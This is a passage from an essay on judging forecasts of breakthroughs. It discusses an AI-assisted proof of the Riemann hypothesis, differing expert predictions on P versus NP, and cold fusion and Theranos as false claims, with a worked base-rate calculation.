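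Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, made the clearest expert error. In March 2026 he said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. He may well have been right about that, since the proof combines ideas from very different parts of number theory. But that supports a date of 2050 only if finding such a connection takes decades, as it usually had for people. Tao was judging the difficulty by how fast human mathematicians work.

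The evidence for faster progress was public. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how AI's results on Olympiad problems had already shocked mathematicians, some of whom had dismissed the models as too error-prone to be useful. During 2025 mathematicians began using the models to prove new theorems. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that each zero was less than 1/2 away from the line, and in the autumn of 2026 AI reduced that limit to 3/8. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at dinner, the night before the announcement, whether a full proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

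A few people had made bolder forecasts. Todd writes that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted the progress in mathematics, and that the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". One of Aaronson's readers had bet a penny that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. Among thousands of readers, someone will nearly always have made the right bet, so successful predictions need the same caution as failed ones.

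Secrecy hardly affected these forecasts. Alpöge finished the proof late on a Sunday, told Amodei, and announced it that Friday. University mathematicians had kept another proof secret for longer. A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted *Hurried Announcement* (2026), with a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, who had used no AI. A colleague of Vakil's had been checking the draft for months, and the plan had been to give Masullo a year at Stanford to polish it. Mathematicians are still checking its 900 pages. If the proof holds, anyone who said in the summer of 2026 that no human was close to one did not know about a result that a few specialists had already read.

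Alpöge was an outsider only because of his employer. He had hoped to work on the hypothesis since he was a student, and he guided Claude to the approach that succeeded. As with Go and protein structure, people trained in the field and working at a technology company applied a new method to it.

### Two experts on P versus NP

Aaronson now regards P versus NP as the greatest remaining problem. The question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Nearly all specialists believe the answer is no, written P ≠ NP, but as of early December 2026 nobody had proved it.

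After a run of AI results in the field, Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof was not far off. Lance Fortnow, another leading complexity theorist, disagreed in a December blog post. He sees no good approach to a proof and stands by his old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

Fortnow and Aaronson are both domain experts who can read the same published results, so they disagree mainly about how to use the evidence. Fortnow looks for a route to the proof and finds none. Aaronson gives more weight to the fact that AI has solved several problems to which people saw no route. A proof next year would count heavily against Fortnow's forecast. Aaronson's is harder to judge because "not far" has no date. If both gave a probability of a proof within the next five years, later readers could compare their forecasts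 fairly.

### Failures that looked like breakthroughs

Many false claims also come from outsiders who have a new method and keep the details secret. On 23 March 1989, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they could explain by chemistry. Both were experienced electrochemists but new to nuclear physics. They had filed for patents and at first gave few details.

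Physicists objected that fusion would have killed the chemists. Fusing heavy hydrogen normally releases a neutron about half the time, so each watt of heat should come with nearly a trillion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stayed near the apparatus for long. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment anyway, and most found nothing. Several of the early successes turned out to be measurement errors, and in November 1989 a panel for the US Department of Energy found no convincing evidence for cold fusion. Supporters have often compared the critics with the people who didn't believe the Wright brothers.

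Theranos had even more of the familiar features. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, at 19, and dropped out of Stanford. She said it could run a wide range of medical tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. The company published almost nothing, citing trade secrets, and some laboratory scientists complained that they could not judge technology they had not seen. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Theranos was running most of its tests on ordinary machines from other companies. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors.

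The 1,000 dismissed claims, ten of them true, can show how much these features are worth. Suppose they appear in 80% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones:

| | True | False | Share that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with the features | 8 | 198 | 3.9% |
| Claims without them | 2 | 792 | 0.25% |

A claim from an outsider with a secret new method is about fifteen times as likely to be true as one without these features, but it is still false 96% of the time. Even this may overstate how useful the features are, because inventors of perpetual motion machines nearly always have them too. If 80% of false claims had these features, the same share as true claims, the features would not help distinguish the two.

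Independent tests separate true claims from false ones much faster. If 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones pass a test, about seven true and ten false claims would pass out of the 206 with the features. A claim that passed would then have a 42% chance of being true, rising to about 93% if it passed a second independent test. Laboratories confirmed uranium fission within weeks of hearing about it in 1939. Cold fusion failed such tests, although far more laboratories tried to reproduce it than fission, and with better instruments.
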